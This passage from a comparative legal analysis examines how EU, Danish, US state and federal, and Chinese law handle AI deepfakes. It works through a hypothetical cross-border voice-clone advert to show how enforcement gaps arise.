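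The Commission is stricter with foreign deployers. It considers them covered if they foresee that the content will spread in the Union, for example because they post a deepfake on the globally accessible internet. That goes further than the recital, because an agency in Lima that posts a Spanish-language advertisement on an open website may foresee some viewers in Madrid without intending to have any. If the Court of Justice follows the Commission, nearly every professional who publishes a deepfake on an open website will have a duty under the Act, usually without knowing it. The Act will reach far fewer foreign deployers if the Court follows the recital closely.

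The Act generally excludes AI systems released under free and open-source licences, but not those covered by Article 50, so their providers and deployers have the usual duties. However, Article 50 applies to AI systems and not to the models inside them. Someone who publishes only a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, has no marking duty, although the Commission encourages them to build marking in. A private user who downloads the weights and runs them at home has no disclosure duty either. A deepfake made this way may therefore reach the public without any mark or label, and without anyone breaking Article 50.

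### Foreign providers without a representative

Article 22 of the AI Act requires foreign providers of high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, to appoint an authorised representative in the Union. Article 54 requires the same of foreign providers of general-purpose models, with an exception for some open-source ones. Article 50 contains no such requirement. The maker of a large video model may need a representative because the model counts as general-purpose. A foreign company that builds a face-swapping app on somebody else's model does not need one, even though it must mark every clip the app makes.

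The company still has the duty and can still be fined. But the authority has nobody in Europe to answer its questions or hand over documents, so it must write to the company abroad, which may not reply. The authority can impose a fine without the company's cooperation, but may be unable to collect it if the company has no European assets and a foreign court will not help.

Article 50 falls under the EU's system of product surveillance, so authorities can order a non-compliant product off the market. The 2019 regulation behind that system also lets them have access to a website restricted, but only as a last resort against a serious risk, which a missing watermark would rarely be. Pressure on the app stores, whose owners have a large presence in Europe, may work better, but it would not affect services that people use through a browser.

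### What the person depicted can do

Article 50 protects the audience, so a company that clones a singer's voice against her wishes complies with it if the recording is properly labelled. Consent matters under the AI Act only in a separate ban on systems that make sexual deepfakes of identifiable people, in effect since 2 December 2026. If the company leaves out the label, the singer, like anyone else with grounds to suspect a breach, can complain to the supervising authority. The authority may then fine the company, but Article 50 does not entitle her to damages or to have the recording removed.

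The European Commission says that a label does not make a deepfake lawful. A deployer who depicts a living person also needs a legal basis under EU data protection law. That law lets people claim compensation, but not from someone acting purely privately. Outside that law, a victim has to rely on national personality rights, which differ between member states.

Denmark has tried to close this gap through copyright law. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), the government announced its proposal in the summer of 2025 and promoted the idea while Denmark held the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU later that year. The intellectual property firm Dennemeyer identifies two main provisions in the bill. Section 73a would prohibit making available to the public, without a person's consent, realistic digital imitations of their physical characteristics, such as appearance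 and voice. Section 65a would do the same for imitations of a performing artist's performance. Both protections would last for 50 years after death.

The Danish Ministry of Culture's (2025) draft would extend section 73a to "all natural persons, including foreign nationals", so a foreigner such as Khaby Lame in Treppoz's example would not have to rely on the law of their home country. The draft does not apply to the Faroe Islands or Greenland, which are part of the Danish kingdom but outside the EU.

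Denmark's 2025 draft was meant to take effect on 31 March 2026. Denmark notified it to the European Commission, which sent comments on 3 February, according to the EU's IP Helpdesk (2026). The culture minister, Zenia Stampe, did not put forward a bill until 8 October. The News International's *Denmark moves to ban AI deepfakes shared without consent* (2026) reported that the bill still needed parliament's approval and that Stampe hoped it would take effect around the turn of the year.

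Stampe said that a main goal was to make technology companies take manipulated content down quickly. Someone had turned her profile photo into a video of her speaking, and she found it intrusive even though it was labelled as satire. The bill still allows satire, parody and social criticism. According to Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026), this does not cover misinformation that poses serious dangers to others. Danish courts would have to decide whether a clip is really satire. Such a right would also give victims a firmer basis for asking a platform to remove a clip, because they could cite a specific law that makes it illegal.

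Melian Pérez and Herrerías Castro (2026), in *Copyright or personality rights?*, call the Danish proposal to use copyright well-intentioned but "fundamentally flawed both conceptually and teleologically", meaning that it fits neither the concepts nor the purpose of the law. The criticism has some merit, since a face is not a work that anyone created. Using copyright might still help a victim whose defendant is abroad. An American court might be more receptive to a Danish claim framed as intellectual property, although a judge could equally treat it as a privacy claim despite the label.

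### Readiness and criticism

It is too early to say how well providers are complying, since the deadline for existing systems passed only on 2 December. The best available indicator is the number of signatories to the code. The European Commission counted about 190 by the end of July, a respectable number for a voluntary document less than two months old. But the list includes deployers as well as providers, and the companies most willing to sign are probably those that already marked their output or planned to. It is also of little use for judging compliance among small apps whose developers never considered signing.

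The marking duty may also have effects outside Europe. A provider can add the mark in the model or rely on one that its model supplier has built in. Either way, the mark would normally appear in output worldwide, and leaving it out elsewhere would take extra work. Large providers with one global product therefore have a reason to mark everything. A company that runs separate versions for different regions has less reason to, and one that wants to avoid the duty can keep its product out of Europe.

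Schmitt, Kruse and colleagues (2026) make the most detailed technical criticism in *Transparency as Architecture*, arguing that providers cannot meet Article 50(2) by adding labels to finished systems. They note that the Act never defines its four criteria in measurable terms, so a provider cannot tell from the text whether a given watermark is good enough. Compression, resizing and cropping, all routine online, often damage watermarks. Without a common format, one company's detector may also miss another company's mark. They analysed two uses, synthetic training data and automated fact-checking, and did not test image or video generators. Fragile watermarks are just as much a problem for deepfakes, but some of the other problems they describe, such as a model learning to treat a watermark as a meaningful feature of its training data, have little to do with deepfakes.

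Schmitt and colleagues read Article 50(2) as requiring both a machine-readable mark and one that people can see, and several of the conflicts they describe come from having to do both at once. In its guidelines, the Commission reads it as requiring only the machine-readable mark and leaves the visible label to deployers. The Commission also defines the four criteria and lets providers use their own detectors until common ones exist. But the definitions are verbal, and the guidelines do not specify what share of marks must survive compression or how often a detector may wrongly flag a genuine photograph. Until a standard or a court sets such figures, a provider and an authority can reasonably disagree about whether a watermark complies.

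A simpler objection is that the duty mostly burdens people who were not going to deceive anyone. An advertising agency will label its deepfake, while a fraudster will use a tool that adds no marks, or remove them. The Commission answers that Article 50 is about transparency, and that other laws decide whether content is illegal. It also expects the marks to help very large platforms find AI-generated content and label it themselves. That would work even when the uploader discloses nothing, as long as the clip came from a compliant generator and still had its mark when it reached the platform.

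## US publicity rights and the federal laws around them

The United States has no general federal requirement to mark or label a synthetic likeness. The person depicted can sue, usually under state law, but federal law limits such claims by shielding hosts and protecting speech. Congress has passed one narrow statute on intimate images and is considering a much broader right.

### Four state statutes

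In 1902 New York's highest court ruled against Abigail Roberson, whose portrait had appeared on thousands of flour advertisements without her permission. The decision angered the public, and the next year the legislature banned using a living person's name or picture for advertising or trade without written consent. A federal judge coined the phrase "right of publicity" in 1953, in a dispute between chewing gum companies over pictures of baseball players. A&O Shearman's *Zooming in on AI* counts about 38 states that now recognise the right, and about 23 of them extend it beyond death.

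Tennessee, New York, California and Illinois have amended their statutes since 2020 to deal with digital replicas, in quite different ways.

| State | Who is protected | Commercial use required? | Protection after death | Who can be liable | Damages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee | Everyone, famous or not | No, if the defendant knowingly publishes an unauthorised voice or likeness | 10 years, then until heirs stop using it commercially for two years | Users, publishers and suppliers of tools made mainly for unauthorised likenesses | Actual losses plus profits, with no general minimum |
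| New York | Any living person; dead performers and personalities who lived in the state when they died | Yes, except for some replicas of dead performers | 40 years | Whoever uses the likeness | For the living, losses with no minimum; for the dead, at least $2,000, plus profits |
| California | Any living person; dead people whose identity had commercial value | Yes, except for replicas of the dead in films, recordings and similar works | 70 years | Whoever knowingly uses the likeness; for replicas of the dead, also distributors | At least $750, plus profits; at least $10,000 for replicas of the dead |
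| Illinois | Everyone, famous or not | No, if the defendant knowingly distributes an unauthorised digital replica | 50 years | Users, distributors and anyone who knowingly helps an infringer | At least $1,000, or actual losses and profits if higher |

Of the states, Tennessee goes furthest with its ELVIS Act (Ensuring Likeness, Voice and Image Security), in force since July 2024, which defines a voice to include a simulation of it. The Act also covers anyone who distributes a tool whose primary purpose or function is to produce a person's likeness or voice without authorisation. A general video generator is probably not covered, since most of its output shows no real person, but an app that offers only cloned celebrity voices seems to be. An app that clones any recording the user uploads is harder to classify, because some users will be cloning their own voices.

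Since January 2025, Illinois has imposed liability on anyone who materially contributes to an infringement after learning of it. The state has no rule aimed at tools, but a company that sells voice-cloning software could be liable under this provision if it keeps serving a customer it knows is infringing someone's rights.

In New York and California, a living person generally still has to show that the use was commercial. Within that limit, the older New York law has adapted fairly well to AI. In July 2025 a federal judge allowed two voice actors to pursue a claim under it against Lovo, a Californian company that they accuse of selling clones of their voices. The Beijing Internet Court upheld a similar claim in 2024. California's statute for living people covers voice clones less well, because courts have read "voice" to mean the person's actual voice. The state's judge-made right of publicity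 is broader, and the singer Bette Midler used it to win a case against Ford over a soundalike in a car advertisement.

Both states have separate laws that let victims of sexual deepfakes sue. The commercial-use requirement therefore matters most for people who appear in other fakes, such as pranks or invented confessions. They may have a defamation claim, but only if the clip conveys something false that damages their reputation.

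### How a defendant can gain from the differences

A fan who clones a living singer's voice and posts the song for free can be liable in Tennessee and Illinois, but probably not under the New York and California publicity statutes. The seller of the cloning tool faces the greatest legal risk in Tennessee. A defendant's best defense is often to argue that the law of a state with weaker protections applies. That argument has a fair chance because, as Dinwoodie notes, American courts have no settled method for choosing which state's law to apply.

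Whether publicity rights survive death can depend on where the person lived. Marilyn Monroe's executors had long maintained, for tax reasons, that she was a New Yorker when she died, and New York did not then recognize publicity rights after death. In 2012, in a dispute with the owners of photographs of her, a federal appeals court held her heirs to that position, so they could not rely on California's law. The same court had already rejected a claim by the estate of Diana, Princess of Wales, against a company selling Diana memorabilia, because British law gave her no right that outlived her. The sellers in both cases benefited from where the woman had lived, which they had not chosen.

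Companies can also plan around the differences between state laws. A film producer choosing a dead star to recreate can check where the candidates lived, since roughly half the states give heirs no publicity rights. New York's law protecting living people applies to use "within this state", so an advertiser can keep a campaign out of New York. A toolmaker can block users in Tennessee, though this would not necessarily protect it if someone elsewhere used the tool to imitate a Nashville singer. These steps cost little compared with moving a business abroad, and the company remains within reach of American courts.

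### Section 230 and the hosts

When the person who posted a clip is anonymous, the victim's only realistic option is often to sue the host. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 generally prevents this by barring courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. A site that hosts a user's fake is therefore usually protected, even if it knows about the clip and leaves it up. A company whose own model generated the clip has a much weaker defense, because it arguably helped create the content.

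The shield has an exception for "any law pertaining to intellectual property". Federal appeals courts disagree about whether this includes state publicity rights.

In *Perfect 10 v. CCBill* (2007), the publisher of an adult magazine sued companies that provided web hosting and payment services to sites it accused of stealing its pictures. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California and other western states, held that Section 230's exception for intellectual property covers only federal law. It reasoned that state laws vary widely and that exposing online services to all of them would defeat Congress's aim of protecting the internet's growth. Publicity claims against hosts therefore fail in that circuit.

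*Hepp v. Facebook* (2021) reached the opposite result. Karen Hepp, a Philadelphia newsreader, found that a dating advertisement on Facebook used a security camera picture taken of her in a shop without her knowledge. The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania and some neighbouring states, allowed her claim against Facebook to proceed, reasoning that "any law" naturally includes state law. The judges described their ruling as a narrow one about commercial use. They also held that a Pennsylvania court had no jurisdiction over Reddit and Imgur, two American companies from another state, so state borders can stop a claim as well as national ones.

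Hepp's reading fits the words of the statute better, but CCBill's gives hosts a more predictable rule. Because of the split, it also matters which court hears a case. Meta's terms of service, for instance, send many disputes with users to California, where CCBill applies. The terms do not bind a victim who has never had an account, but most people have one.

### Satire, news and the First Amendment

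The First Amendment protects speech from the government, including from laws that private people enforce through the courts. News reports and satire have strong protection, and each of the four states makes exceptions for them in its statute or case law. In *Hustler v. Falwell* (1988) the Supreme Court rejected a preacher's claim for emotional distress over a crude parody advertisement. To win such a claim, a public figure must show that the publication made a false statement of fact and that the publisher knew it was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. A parody that viewers recognise as a joke doesn't make such a statement, but a realistic fake with no sign of humour may well do so.

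First Amendment protection is weaker when a work only reproduces someone. The Supreme Court held in 1977 that a television station could be liable for broadcasting a human cannonball's entire act, even on the news. California's courts ask whether the creator has transformed the likeness into something new. In 2013 a federal appeals court applied this test to a video game that reproduced college football players doing what they were famous for, and ruled against the game's maker. A voice clone singing in the original singer's style would have similar difficulty passing this test.

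Legislators who target political deepfakes have had less success. California passed laws against deceptive election content after a parody video used a clone of Kamala Harris's voice during the 2024 election. Christopher Kohls, who made the video, challenged the laws. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down one for violating the First Amendment and another, which required large platforms to remove or label such content, for conflicting with Section 230. American parodists can often refuse to label their work, whereas neither China nor the EU fully exempts satire from labeling.

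### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent. It covers both genuine images and "digital forgeries", meaning computer-made images that a reasonable person could not tell from real ones. If the victim is an adult, prosecutors must also show that the publisher intended harm or that harm resulted, and that the image is not a matter of public concern. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a child. Threatening to publish such an image is also a crime. Most pornographic fakes fall outside publicity law because they have no commercial purpose, but the Act does not require one.

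Cole (2026), in *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*, reported that James Strahler received 15 years for crimes involving real and AI-generated sexual images and threats of violence against numerous victims. A term that long clearly reflects more than one offence, so it is a poor guide to the sentence for posting a single fake.

Since 19 May 2026, the Act's second part has required platforms that mainly host users' content to offer a way to report such images, remove a reported image within 48 hours and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. These duties also cover sites that regularly publish non-consensual intimate images as part of their business, but not email or internet access providers. Only the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, can enforce them, so a victim cannot sue a platform under the Act for missing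 the deadline. The FTC can seek civil penalties.

The FTC sent warning letters to a dozen websites in May. In September, its *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) directed people to a dedicated complaints site once the 48 hours had passed. The FTC's *Understanding the Take It Down Act* (2026) advertises a December event for librarians, whom people often ask for help. These are sensible first steps, but penalties against sites that ignored requests would be much better evidence that the duty works, particularly for sites that profit from this material.

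The Act has no clause specifically about foreign platforms. It defines a covered platform by what the service does and does not require an American office, and the criminal offence applies to conduct "in interstate or foreign commerce". The FTC's general powers also extend to some foreign conduct that causes foreseeable injury in the United States. Courts will have to decide how far this language reaches in each case.

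Free speech groups worry more about removals than prosecutions. A platform that removes lawful content in good faith faces no liability, and the Act has no penalty for false reports and no procedure for the person who posted the image to object. The 48-hour deadline leaves little time to check a disputed claim, so a cautious company will tend to delete the image. Trump gave critics an argument in March 2025 when he told Congress that he planned to use the law himself. However, the duty covers only intimate images, which limits how much political speech it can affect.

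### What the NO FAKES Act would do

The NO FAKES Act would extend federal protection to every kind of digital replica. Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* describes the bill introduced on 20 May 2026 as the fourth version in roughly three years. The revised text by Senators Chris Coons and Marsha Blackburn, the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), would give each individual the right to authorise highly realistic, computer-generated versions of their voice or appearance, whether or not the person is famous or the use is commercial. The bill defines "individual" as any human being, living or dead, so the right would not be limited to Americans.

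The right would last for life and 10 years afterwards. Heirs could then renew it five years at a time, up to 70 years after death, if they could show recent authorised public use. People could license their likeness but not sell the right while alive, and a living adult's licence could generally last no more than 10 years. These limits are meant to protect young actors and singers who might otherwise sign away control of their likeness in a first contract.

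Under the bill, anyone who knowingly makes an unauthorised replica public could be liable. An individual would owe at least $5,000 per work and most companies at least $25,000, or the victim's losses plus the defendant's profits if that were more. Labelling the clip as AI-generated would be no defence, even if the label fully satisfied the EU's disclosure duty.

Toolmakers would be liable if their product was primarily designed or marketed to make unauthorised replicas of "a specifically identified individual", or had little other commercial use. This seems narrower than Tennessee's rule. A service that sells a clone of a particular singer would be covered, but the maker of a face-swapping app that accepts any photograph could argue that the app was not designed to replicate anyone in particular.

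Sites that mainly host users' uploads would have to do the following to avoid liability:

- register an agent with the Copyright Office to receive complaints
- remove a reported replica as soon as technologically and practically feasible
- use a digital fingerprint to find and remove matching copies uploaded later
- take reasonable steps to tell both the complainant and the uploader

The bill sets no deadline in hours. It expressly excludes any general duty to monitor beyond these fingerprint matches, although Tech Times' *NO FAKES Act Heads to Senate Vote June 18* (2026) reported that platforms would have to monitor all AI-generated likeness content. Because the fingerprint must be specific enough that it almost never matches a different file, an uploader might defeat it by trimming or re-editing the clip.

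A platform that made no good-faith effort to comply would owe $5,000 for each display or copy, up to $750,000 per work. Failing to register an agent would count against the platform. The agent would not have to be in the United States, so a foreign site could register and still have no American assets.

The bill would also be treated as intellectual property law under Section 230, so hosts could not claim that section's immunity against it anywhere in the country. Victims could ask a court clerk for a subpoena requiring a platform to identify an anonymous uploader, but the platform could disclose only the information it has, which may be no more than a throwaway email address.

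The bill would displace state claims over digital replicas in expressive works, except for claims that existed on 2 January 2025 and state statutes on sexual and election-related replicas. The Illinois amendment and California's rule on replicas of the dead would survive because both took effect on 1 January 2025, as would the older ELVIS Act. A New York amendment from December 2025 on replicas of dead performers might not survive. Companies would therefore face a federal right on top of most existing state laws, although states would find it harder to add new ones.

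### The case for the bill and the objections to it

Supporters argue that everyone should be able to decide how their voice and face are used, and that protection should not depend on where someone lives. Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) reported that the actors' union SAG-AFTRA had gathered more than 16,000 signatures in support, and that YouTube and TikTok also backed the bill. Platforms may prefer one notice procedure to uncertain claims under different state laws. Record labels also have an interest in the bill because it would let them sue over replicas of artists under exclusive contract, as they can in Tennessee.

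The free-speech objections to the bill are about platforms removing clips before a court sees them. The bill exempts news, documentaries, commentary, satire and parody, unless the replica is sexually explicit. But a platform must decide quickly whether an exemption applies, and it risks damages only if it leaves the clip up. NetChoice, a technology industry group, told Roll Call that this gives companies an incentive to remove lawful content too aggressively.

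The sponsors have addressed part of this. Someone who knowingly sends a false notice would owe at least $25,000, a safeguard that the TAKE IT DOWN Act lacks. A registered platform that reasonably believed a clip was not a digital replica would owe only actual damages. But the appeal procedure is still a serious weakness. An uploader must give their name and address, sign before a notary and consent to the jurisdiction of an American court. Even then, the platform may choose not to restore the clip, and must wait at least 14 days if it does. An anonymous satirist would probably give up, and a satirical clip about an election a week away would be restored too late.

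The committee approved the bill by voice vote on 18 June. RIAA's *Unanimous Senate Action Advances NO FAKES Act* (2026), a statement from the recording industry's trade association, called the vote unanimous, but Roll Call noted that senators from both parties had raised concerns, mostly about speech. BillTrack50, a legislative tracking service, shows that the bill went on the Senate calendar on 24 June.

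On 30 September Blackburn tried to pass the NO FAKES Act by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block, and Ted Cruz objected. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) reported his concern that the bill could cover satire from sites like The Onion or the AI-generated images that Trump shares. Cory Booker had blocked Cruz's own TAKE IT DOWN bill the same way in 2024, and that bill became law the following year. The NO FAKES Act must pass both chambers before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, or its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

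### Attempts to override state AI laws

The bill is also part of a wider argument about whether states should regulate AI at all. In May 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws as part of a budget bill. Cruz and Blackburn then negotiated a five-year version with exceptions, including one for laws protecting a person's likeness. The exceptions would not have applied to laws that placed an undue burden on AI, so the ELVIS Act could still have been challenged. Blackburn withdrew her support, and the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1.

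In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the task force has to persuade judges that a law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. The White House made proposals for legislation in March 2026, and the RIAA says they support the approach in the NO FAKES Act.

Blackburn's office told Roll Call in June that she was negotiating a package with the White House. The package would override state laws on some AI and child safety topics and add the NO FAKES Act, children's online safety rules and age verification. The technology industry would get the pre-emption it wants in return for federal protections that many companies have resisted. Raw Story reported that Cruz told Trump over the summer that the package had no realistic chance of passing the Senate.

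## One video tested against three bodies of law

A hypothetical advert can show how the Chinese, European and American rules interact. Suppose a marketing agency in Novi Sad, Serbia, wants to sell an energy drink to Germans. It feeds old interviews with a country singer from Nashville into the overseas edition of a Chinese video app, which produces a clip of her recommending the drink in German. The Chinese company sells this edition in Europe and the United States but not in mainland China. The agency posts the clip without a label on a video platform with headquarters in California and a subsidiary in Ireland. Someone then copies it to another site, whose operator nobody can trace. The singer never agreed to any of this. Nearly all the viewers are in Germany.

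| Actor | Law that applies on paper | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Serbian agency | EU: duty to disclose the deepfake, and German personality rights. US: Tennessee's ELVIS Act, if an American court takes the case. China: none. | German authorities and courts, but they cannot collect in Serbia. A Tennessee court, if it has jurisdiction, with the same problem. Serbian courts, under whichever law their own rules select. |
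| Chinese app company | EU: duty to mark the app's output. US: the ELVIS Act, if the app exists mainly to make unauthorised likenesses. China: possibly the Deep Synthesis Provisions. | EU authorities, with difficulty. The CAC and Chinese courts, easily, if the company has broken a rule that they apply. |
| American platform | US: state publicity claims, unless Section 230 blocks them. EU: liability if it knows of illegal content and leaves it up. China: none. | American courts. Irish courts for all the harm, and German courts for harm in Germany. |
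| Copy site | The same private claims as against the platform. | Nobody directly. Search engines and internet providers could make the site harder to reach. |

Every actor falls under at least one set of rules, so the problem is mostly enforcement. German authorities have a clear rule to apply to the agency but little power to enforce it. China could shut down the app company, but the company may not have broken any Chinese rule.

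### Suing the agency in Europe

The agency used the app professionally and made the advert for Germans, so the AI Act required it to disclose the deepfake. But a fine would not compensate the singer. To get damages, she needs a private claim and a court that will hear it.

The *eDate* rule, which lets victims sue where they have their centre of interests, doesn't help the singer, because hers is in Tennessee and the rule only gives jurisdiction to EU courts. Since the agency is also based outside the EU, a German court would apply its national rules on jurisdiction. Treppoz expects this to make little difference in practice, since most countries let victims sue where the wrong occurred. The singer could probably sue in Germany for the harm done there.

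The judge would then have to decide which law applies. Because the EU's Rome II regulation excludes personality rights, Germany uses its own rule, which applies the law of the place where the defendant acted, here Serbia, unless the victim opts for the law of the place where the harm occurred. The singer would probably choose German law, which protects people against the unauthorised use of their image or voice in advertising.

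If she won in Germany, she would still have to enforce the judgment in Serbia. EU member states readily enforce each other's judgments, but Serbia is not a member. The 2019 Hague convention on foreign judgments doesn't help, because it excludes defamation, privacy and intellectual property. Dinwoodie notes that an earlier attempt at a broad treaty floundered in 2000 and 2001, largely over intellectual property. A Serbian court would therefore decide under its own law whether to enforce the German judgment.

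She might do better to sue in Novi Sad from the start, since a Serbian judgment would need no recognition there. But she would have to litigate in a foreign language, possibly under a law her own lawyers don't know, over an advert that may have earned the agency a few thousand euros.

### Suing the agency in the United States

Tennessee's ELVIS Act fits the facts well because the agency used a recognisable voice to sell a product. But an American court also needs power over the defendant. Constitutional due process requires the defendant to have meaningful links of its own with the state where the case is heard.

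Two Supreme Court cases show when people can sue an outsider in their home state. In *Calder v. Jones* (1984) the Court let the actress Shirley Jones sue two Florida journalists in California, because their article drew on Californian sources and concerned her life and work there. In *Walden v. Fiore* (2014) it refused to let two gamblers sue in Nevada over cash that an officer had seized from them at an airport in Georgia, because the officer had done nothing in Nevada, even though they felt the loss there. The Serbian agency imitated a Nashville voice but addressed only Germans, which looks closer to *Walden*. The singer would have a much better case for suing in Tennessee if the agency had also tried to sell the drink there.

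The NO FAKES Act would create a federal claim, which would make it easier to establish jurisdiction over a foreign defendant, however strong or weak the right itself is. A federal court can sometimes add together a foreign defendant's links with the whole country when no single state has enough.

A court that took the case would have to choose the governing law. If it looked to the plaintiff's domicile, as American judges in publicity cases often have, it would apply the ELVIS Act. Dinwoodie suspects that this habit came from cases about dead celebrities' estates, and compares their influence to that of older cases about guest statutes, which limit a passenger's right to sue the driver. American choice-of-law rules for accidents developed largely from those older cases, and some scholars think they shaped the law too much.

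His deeper objection is that American publicity rights have become a form of property. Courts do not usually make the existence of an intellectual property right depend on where its owner comes from, because countries have promised in treaties to treat foreign owners no worse than their own. But under the domicile rule, a singer from a country with no publicity right could lose in an American court even if the advert ran only in America.

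In 2008 the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics, proposed instead applying the law of each state where direct and substantial damage occurs. For this advert, that would mainly be Germany. The singer's strongest argument for Tennessee law would then be that the advert harmed her career at home. Dinwoodie agrees that publicity rights are now mostly economic, but he is less sure about deepfake claims, which also involve dignity, autonomy and deception. He suggests that courts might apply the law of the place with the most significant relationship to the case, giving a lot of weight to the place of damage.

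### Morrison, Abitron and the NO FAKES Act

The singer could also claim false endorsement under the Lanham Act, but American courts presume that federal statutes apply only within the United States. Under the two-step test the Supreme Court set out in *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), a court first asks whether Congress clearly meant the provision to apply abroad. If it did not, the court identifies the provision's "focus" and uses it to decide whether the case is domestic.

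The U.S. Supreme Court's *Abitron Austria GmbH et al. v. Hetronic International, Inc.* (2023) made that second step harder for plaintiffs. Hetronic, an American company, makes remote controls for construction equipment. A former distributor used its brand on products sold mostly in Europe, and a jury awarded Hetronic about $96 million for infringements worldwide. The Supreme Court overturned the judgment. All nine justices agreed that the relevant parts of the Lanham Act do not apply abroad, but split five to four over what makes a case domestic. The majority required the infringing use itself to take place in the United States. The other four would have accepted foreign conduct that was likely to confuse American consumers.

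The singer would probably lose on either view, because the agency acted in Serbia and the people it misled were in Germany. If many Americans had also seen the advert, the result would depend on where the law treats an online advert as taking place. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, who joined the majority, left open the possibility that the law covers some uses on foreign servers that reach American consumers. Dinwoodie once expected the minority's approach to prevail eventually, but lower courts have so far not adopted it. In *Doctor's Best v. Nature's Way*, for instance, a Ninth Circuit judge wrote that plaintiffs must show both use and likely confusion in the United States.

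Dinwoodie warns that the NO FAKES Act could prove "quite toothless" if courts read it in the same way. A producer in Serbia could make a clone of an American singer without committing any relevant act in the United States. Congress could prevent this by clearly stating that the Act covers certain foreign conduct, and Dinwoodie argues that nobody could reasonably object, because the EU has already done so. A general reference to "foreign commerce" would not be enough, since the Court has repeatedly held that even an express reference of this kind does not extend a statute abroad. The criminal offence in the TAKE IT DOWN Act uses similar words, so a foreign defendant might raise the same argument.

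### The app company and the platform

The app company has assets and a known address, but its overseas edition is largely outside China's rules on generative AI. It must still mark the app's output under the AI Act because it sells the app in Europe. If it failed to, European authorities could fine it, but the singer would receive nothing.

She could sue the company in China, where any judgment would be easy to enforce. China's 2010 choice-of-law statute applies the law of the victim's habitual residence when someone infringes personality rights online. A judge in Hangzhou might therefore have to apply the ELVIS Act, which is tougher on toolmakers than most laws. The company would reply that its app makes all kinds of video and that the agency chose to misuse it. The outcome is hard to predict, and Peng and Lee note that civil litigation over deepfakes is still relatively limited in China.

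There may be another claim if the company trained its model on her recordings. Treppoz gives the example of a system that makes deepfakes of the actress Catherine Deneuve and was presumably trained on her performances. Under the AI Act, a company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market needs a policy for complying with EU copyright law, wherever it trained the model. A company that trained its model in Japan, where training generally needs no permission, might break the AI Act without infringing anyone's copyright. Whether a performer could also sue depends on whether judges consider each act of copying separately or the whole activity, including its European audience.

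The platform is much easier to find than the agency, but Section 230 may protect it in the United States. Two appeals courts disagreed about this in *CCBill* and *Hepp*, and neither court covers Tennessee. The singer's manager would probably start with the platform's complaint form. The platform might remove the advert under its own rules, even if the law doesn't require it.

If it refused, she could sue its subsidiary in Ireland, since EU law generally allows claimants to sue a company where it is based. She could also sue in Germany, but only for the harm done there, a limit that matters for removal. In *Bolagsupplysningen and Ilsjan* (2017), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, a Swedish trade association had put an Estonian company on an online blacklist for alleged fraud. The association's forum carried about 1,000 comments, some of them calling for violence against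 the company and its staff. The company and an employee sued in Estonia for correction, removal and damages.

The Court held that a company, like an individual, can sue for all its damage where it has its centre of interests. But claimants cannot seek removal in the courts of every country where people can read a page. According to IPPT's *CJEU on jurisdiction regarding online publications*, a summary of the ruling, the Court treated removal as "single and indivisible", so only a court that can rule on the whole damage may order it. The Nashville singer would therefore have to go to an Irish court to have the advert taken down, even though the audience is in Germany. It is less clear whether a German court could order the platform to block the advert for users in Germany only.

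None of this would affect the copy site. She could perhaps win a judgment against its unknown operator but would have nobody to collect it from.

### A hobbyist instead of the agency

Suppose instead that the clip comes from a fan in Novi Sad who thought it would be funny to hear the singer praise an energy drink in German and who isn't selling anything. The AI Act's disclosure duty no longer applies, because it covers only professional users. The app company still has to mark the output, and the singer can still bring a private claim in Germany.

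In the United States the false endorsement claim would be even weaker, because the fan has nothing to sell. The fan could still be liable under the ELVIS Act, but might argue that the clip is a parody. If the singer had lived in Los Angeles, a court that followed the domicile rule would apply California's weaker publicity law instead.

The bigger change is practical, because a fan, unlike a business, may post under a pseudonym and have very little money. Real-name registration would identify a fan who used the mainland edition of a Chinese app, but the mainland rules do not necessarily apply to the overseas edition. Even if the singer identified the fan, a lawsuit in Serbia would probably cost her more than she could recover.

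If the fan lived across the border in Hungary, that would help her more than most changes in the substantive law. The fan would then be based in the EU, and courts throughout the Union could generally enforce a German judgment. Treppoz imagines the maker of the Khaby Lame deepfake as an extremist activist living in Hungary, so there would be a clear way to enforce an Italian judgment for Lame.

### A French singer

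Suppose the agency instead clones a singer who lives and works in Paris, and the other facts stay the same. She has a home court in the Union, and *eDate* covers her case against the platform's Irish subsidiary.

Two disputes led to that ruling. In one, a man convicted in Germany of murdering an actor wanted an Austrian website to stop using his full name. In the other, the French actor Olivier Martinez sued the publisher of the *Sunday Mirror* in Paris over an online article about him and the singer Kylie Minogue. The publisher argued that posting an article in Britain had no close link with France. The Court of Justice answered that a victim's home court is best placed to judge the effect on the victim's reputation and private life.

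Treppoz calls this "a small revolution" because European law normally makes claimants sue in the defendant's court. As recently as 2004, the Court of Justice of the European Union had refused to let an investor sue at home simply because the loss was felt there. Treppoz also reads the Court's judgment in *eDate Advertising GmbH v X* (2011) as giving the claimant's home court power over damage worldwide. The Court's press release is narrower and refers to damage "within the territory of the European Union", a difference that would matter to a singer with a large audience in Canada.

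French courts would apply their own broad jurisdiction rules to a claim against the Serbian agency. Article 14 of the Civil Code, which dates from 1804, lets French nationals bring most claims against foreigners in France, even when the events happened abroad.

It is less certain which law applies in the French singer's case. Treppoz finds no clear French precedent on where an online infringement of personality rights takes place. His Catherine Deneuve example therefore holds only if judges choose the victim's centre of interests, or if the draft French code is adopted, since its Article 95 would require them to.

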